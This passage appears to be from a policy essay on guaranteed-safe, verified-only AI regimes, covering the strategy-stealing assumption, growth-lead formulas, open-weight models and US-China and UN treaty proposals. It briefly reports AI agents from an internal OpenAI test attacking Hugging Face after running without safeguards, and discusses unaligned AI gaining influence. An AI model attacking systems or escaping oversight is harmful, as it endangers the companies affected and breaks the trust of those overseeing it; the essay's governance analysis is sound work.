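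### Pathogens and persuasion

Some attacks don't rely on software flaws. Compulsory checks on DNA synthesisers could stop a terrorist from ordering a virus, but a defecting government could build its own machines. Defence would then depend on things like early detection, clean indoor air and fast vaccine production. Guaranteed-safe AI could help schedule vaccine factories and deliveries. It would have more trouble designing the vaccine, because nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove a new vaccine safe. Clinical trials could test the design instead, but only if the regime let researchers use AI designs that had no safety proof.

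Persuasion is even harder to guard against. An unrestricted AI could talk an employee into handing over a password, or run a campaign to convince voters that their country should drop the rule. Countries in the regime could require guarantees for their own chatbots, but they would have much less control over messages from abroad. They couldn't easily respond with persuasive AI of their own, because nobody has written a formal specification for honest argument.

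### Why the safe side cannot copy every move

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a condition under which people would still have about 99% of the influence over the distant future. For any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, people with similar resources must have a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. If the AI would get rich by building solar farms, for example, people could build solar farms too. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it.

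A verified-only regime breaks this assumption by design, because the safe side may copy a move only if somebody can specify it formally and prove it safe. It can copy a better way to run power stations, after a delay, but not a propaganda campaign or open-ended research by AI agents.

Hugging Face ran into a mild version of this problem. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could download and run on their own computers. Under a verified-only regime, they might not have had that option, because an analysis of a break-in has no formal specification.

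In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy, let alone copy it. Christiano replied that they could tell an aligned AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and leave the method to the AI. That reply doesn't help guaranteed-safe AI, because the instruction is far from a formal specification, and people are supposed to understand the specification before they trust the proof.

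The game-theory argument also assumes that whatever one side loses, the other gains. If both can lose, the more careful side may surrender even when the two are equally strong. Suppose A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0, while B values its own victory at 3 and every other outcome at 0. A moves first, and each side in turn can surrender, wait or attack. An attack wins 60% of the time and otherwise ruins both sides. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

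If A waits, B will attack, because B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from attacking and only 1.5 from waiting. A can then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Attacking first would give A an expected 1.8, but surrendering would give it 2, so A does best to surrender. Countries that adopted a burdensome rule because they feared disaster could easily end up in A's position against a reckless defector.

### How long a lead in resources lasts

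A rival that gains a one-off advantage takes a fixed share of influence. A verification rule costs something every year, so the loss compounds. Suppose the countries in the regime start with L times the defectors' resources, and the defectors' resources grow relative to theirs by a fraction d each year. The two sides are equal after

T = ln(L) / ln(1 + d)

years. For example, let the regime grow by 10% a year and the defectors by 21%. Since 1.21/1.10 = 1.10, d is 10%. Defectors who start with 1% of the world's resources face a lead of 99 to 1, and they catch up after about 48 years. The table gives the number of years for other cases.

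| Defectors' starting share | d = 10% | d = 25% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 21 | 11 | 7 |
| 5% | 31 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 23 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Growth affects the time more than starting size does. Reducing the defectors' share from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the time, but raising d from 10% to 100% cuts it to about a seventh.

The competitiveness fraction therefore matters much more here than in Dalrymple's two-player game. Suppose economies would grow by 2% a year without advanced AI, and unrestricted AI adds 20 percentage points to that. If guaranteed-safe AI adds only 5% as much, an economy that uses it and starts 99 times larger than an unrestricted rival stays ahead for 27 years. At Dalrymple's 16.9%, it stays ahead for 31 years, and at 50%, for 54.

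These figures are too pessimistic if the regime can learn from the defectors. A new battery or drug is usually easier to test than to invent, so countries in the regime could buy or copy it and check it themselves. If these countries caught up with every advance after two years, the defectors would gain only two years of extra growth. With d at 50%, the defectors would become 1.5² = 2.25 times as large relative to the rest, and a group that began with 1% would level off at just over 2%. But defectors would keep their most useful discoveries secret. Some would be ways to make unrestricted AI more capable, which the regime couldn't use even if it knew about them.

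The figures are too optimistic in other respects, because defectors could become dangerous long before they caught up. Unrestricted AI might let a small army react faster than a large one whose systems had to wait for a certificate. If the regime needed ten times the defectors' resources to be secure, the 48 years in the example would fall to 24.

### What downloadable models change

Defectors can download models that the Singapore Consensus put at 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones, which makes them much stronger than if they had to develop their own AI. GLM-5.2's work at Hugging Face shows that such models can already handle serious security tasks. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a verified-only regime that began today would face defectors a year or less behind.

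The short gap between the best private models and downloadable ones leaves little time to secure vulnerable systems. Suppose the best private models become able to break into a type of controller that water companies use, and the companies need three years to replace it. If downloadable models gain the same ability 3 to 12 months later, the companies would remain exposed for another 24 to 33 months. Software that updates itself, such as a web browser, could get a verified replacement in time.

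A regime could forbid its members from publishing new models. Defectors would then have to improve the old ones themselves, which takes chips and skilled people. But a single country that kept publishing would keep every defector within a few months of its best models. Chips are easier to withhold because each exists in only one place, while a downloaded model can be copied at no cost. Defectors need a great deal of hardware to run hundreds of agents at once, so limits on hardware would slow them down much more reliably than limits on software.

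### How few defectors, and how far behind

When the threat is an attack, the number of defecting groups can matter more than their wealth. Suppose each of 100 groups has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds within 15 years is about 78%. To keep that chance to 10%, the regime would have to reduce the number of groups to seven or make each group's yearly chance about 14 times smaller.

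Hardening could lower each group's chance, but only if defenders finished before the defectors got the relevant ability. If water companies need three years, the defectors' AI has to be at least three years behind, and the gap is now less than one year. AI that writes proofs could shorten the work on software, but it would do less to speed up replacing pumps and controllers. Nobody could prove people immune to persuasion, however long the delay.

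For growth, the formula gives the largest share of the world's resources that the defectors could start with if the regime has to keep a tenfold lead:

| Defectors' relative growth advantage, d | Tenfold lead for 5 years | Tenfold lead for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |

The United States and China each produce well over a tenth of the world's output, so the regime could not hold a tenfold lead if either stayed out. It could probably withstand a few small, poor countries for as long as 15 years if unrestricted AI gave them only a modest growth advantage. If that advantage doubled their size relative to the regime every year, even a very small country would become dangerous within 15 years unless the regime's members stopped it, for instance with sanctions or sabotage.

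The regime's members could also keep some unrestricted AI in reserve, to use only against attackers. That would restore some of their ability to copy a rival's moves. But the reserve would be an exception to the verified-only rule, and it could cause the kind of accident the rule is meant to prevent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came from an internal test at OpenAI, where they ran without the safeguards the company uses for its public models.

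## What an international agreement would need, and how near one is

The United States and China are each too large for a verified-only regime to leave out. An agreement would have to bind two governments that distrust each other to a rule that costs both of them money every year. Negotiators would have to settle:

- who must join before the others will accept the cost
- what triggers the rule, such as an amount of training computation or a dangerous ability
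- how members check on one another
- what happens to a member that breaks the rule
- how long the rule lasts, and how a member can leave

A rule that is cheap to follow can work with vague answers to some of these questions because nobody gains much by cheating, but an expensive rule gives every member a reason to cheat. To use invented figures, if cheating were worth £100 billion to a country and the other members had a 25% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed £400 billion to deter cheating.

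If countries can leave an agreement easily, its other provisions can fail. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that already had large data centres could start training unrestricted AI on the day its notice ran out.

### What a certificate can show a rival

The proof certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues propose could help governments that distrust each other, because outsiders can audit them.

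Suppose the United States and China agreed to require certificates for AI that dispatches power on an electric grid. Chinese engineers would hand over the world model, the specification and the certificate, and American engineers would run the certificate through their own checker. If it passed, the Americans would know that the system met the specification in that world model, without having to trust the Chinese engineers. With a report of test results, they would have to trust whoever chose the questions and recorded the answers.

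The Americans would still have to agree that the world model resembled the Chinese grid. They would also need a way to confirm that the certified system was the one running. China might be reluctant to give a rival a detailed model of how its grid could fail, although inspectors could perhaps read the model on Chinese premises without taking a copy.

The larger gap is that a certificate covers only declared systems and provides no evidence about undeclared data centres. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that solving the technical problem isn't enough if some countries don't adopt the solution.

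In the main example of Dalrymple's two-player model, a government needs to be 57% confident in its rival before restraint is the better choice. Suppose American officials put the chance of a secret Chinese project at 50%. Their confidence is then too low, and flawless certificates for every declared system would do little to raise it. If American intelligence would find such a project 60% of the time and has found nothing, the chance of a secret project falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, and confidence rises to 71%. In this example, certificates matter only after spies and inspectors have raised confidence enough to make an agreement possible.

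### A draft agreement to halt

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft articles with commentary. The United States and China would form the first executive council, each with a veto.

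The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover models that are already common, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

Within 120 days, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to check that each run above 10²² operations used only methods on an approved list, then approve it in writing. To find hidden chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections that one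 member could demand of another.

Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years the 16-chip limit would have to drop to a single chip to give the same protection. Dalrymple's plan assumed up to 15 years of restraint, and no limit on hardware alone would stay effective that long unless algorithms stopped improving.

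Members would respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with any other means they had to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The halt could last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is a several-year record of alignment researchers solving the problems they set out to solve.

### Three other proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could continue work above a computing threshold only under supervision. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of each developer's models, security and management, and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable.

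Haydn Belfield's plan relies more on rewards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on the threat of sabotage for restraint, rather than a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and end by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

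| Proposal | Who takes part | Trigger | Checking | Response to a breach | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft halt agreement | The US and China, then nearly everyone | 10²⁴ training operations | Declared chips, inspectors, intelligence | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Possibly decades |
| Conditional treaty | Signatories, through their AI safety institutes | A computing threshold | Audits | An order to pause | Each pause lasts until the risk is acceptable |
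| Chips for regulation | Any country that wants advanced chips | Computing thresholds in national law | An agency certifies each country's regulation | Loss of chip imports | While the country stays certified |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any state able to strike | A rival's bid for dominance | Mainly espionage | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks | While each side can strike the other |

A proof requirement would fit most easily into Belfield's plan. The agency could refuse to certify a country unless its law required formal guarantees for, say, AI that controls power stations. Under the conditional treaty, auditors could ask for a certificate before they let a project continue. Under either plan, requiring proofs for every model above the threshold would in practice amount to a halt, because so much of what frontier models do has no specification.

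The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues is designed to halt AI development, but it allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A technical body could require a proof before granting an exemption. However, the draft restricts how people train AI, whereas guaranteed-safe AI restricts how people use an AI's outputs. Scher and colleagues think controls on running AI would have to be more invasive than controls on training it. Their inspectors would first determine whether a chip was training a model or running one. If proofs were required, inspectors would also have to distinguish certified from uncertified use, perhaps with the help of guarantee processors on the chips.

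Sabotage can enforce only a halt, because cutting the power to a data centre stops systems with safety proofs as well as those without. A government could show a rival its certificates in the hope of avoiding an attack, but the rival would have no duty to accept them. States also haven't agreed where ordinary progress ends and a bid for dominance begins, so one could attack a project that its owner considered harmless.

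A halt is easier to check than a proof requirement, but much harder to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI and America's lead in AI.

### Who has to join

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

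This estimate does not show that the United States could set the rules without China, because it compares two sites, not two countries, and a gap in computing only slows a developer down. A training run that takes a week at Colossus 2 would take about 14 weeks at the Huawei site if both used their chips equally well. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody else did, they expect the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

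How many countries must join depends on the trigger. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed can perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. At the 2025 price, those chips would cost about $31 million, which almost any government and many companies could afford. Performing 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law, in the same time would take 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $3 billion. An agreement with the higher trigger could therefore work with few members, while one with the lower trigger would need nearly every country to join or very tight control over chip sales.

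Controlling AI chip sales would require Taiwan's cooperation, because most AI chips are made there, but China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The computing gap also affects what each side would want from a deal. A common cap on training would end the United States' lead, and might suit China for that reason. Belfield's offer of chips in return for regulation should appeal most to a country short of them, but China may not want them on those terms. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed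 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports new American limits on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. The American government is using chips to stay ahead, and would have to change that policy before it could make Belfield's offer.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have reached understandings on AI before. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials had also met in Geneva that year to discuss AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that these talks did not continue after the American administration changed. A verification rule that has to last ten years would need to remain in force through at least two American presidential elections.

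At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, but that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

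The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models. This might be useful groundwork, because two governments that can't agree on how to test a model are unlikely to agree on a formal specification. The incident channel falls well short of verification, because each government will decide what to report. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

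After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that American laboratories still had to keep their lead. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, but does not mention military use. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

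Trump has also ruled out the kind of agreement a verified-only regime would need, at least for now. At the Shenzhen meeting he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he also said some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. He may accept a narrow deal with China while rejecting a worldwide one, but a narrow deal would leave out other countries that would have to take part if the training threshold were low.

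### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Smaller groups have made stronger written commitments. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

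The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter because they make the two strongest families of models. Google and every Chinese developer could still sell whatever those companies agreed to hold back. That hardly matters while the promises are easy to keep, but it would matter a great deal if the signatories had to prove each model safe.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a broader framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked countries to develop one within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). In September, he had warned that voluntary pauses would fail if they were "isolated,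 unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He seems to have meant inspection and testing, not mathematical proof. He also compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where governments hold manufacturers to account. He can't compel anyone to negotiate, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

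### Why companies can't easily agree first

The companies might try to reach an agreement before governments do, but they are divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September, several executives signed an agreement with Trump that relies mainly on self-regulation.

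American antitrust law is another obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, so this suit may fail.

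A pact to sell only AI with certificates would be riskier, because it would be an actual agreement to keep products off the market. A safety motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

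Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work didn't have to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law is much less of a problem for a treaty than for a deal among companies. Companies are allowed to lobby together for a law, and a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. If governments agreed to require proofs and wrote the requirement into national law, companies could comply without making a deal among themselves.

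### Which parts exist

As of early December 2026, no international agreement restricts frontier AI in a way that would significantly burden a major developer. The United States and China are talking, which is the most important condition for membership, but neither has accepted a limit on training or use. Negotiators could borrow a computing threshold from European or Californian law to determine when restrictions apply. To check compliance, they have an alert channel and a plan to compare testing methods, but no inspections or chip register. They haven't agreed on penalties or how long a restriction would last.

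None of the published accounts of these agreements mentions proofs or formal guarantees. The understanding on military AI comes closest to something engineers could prove. They could write a specification that weapons software never launches an attack without a valid code from an authorised person. DARPA's engineers proved a similar rule for their quadcopter. But the software would still meet the specification if an officer approved every target the AI suggested, without time to think. Each government would also have to let the other's engineers check the proof against real weapons, and neither has offered to.
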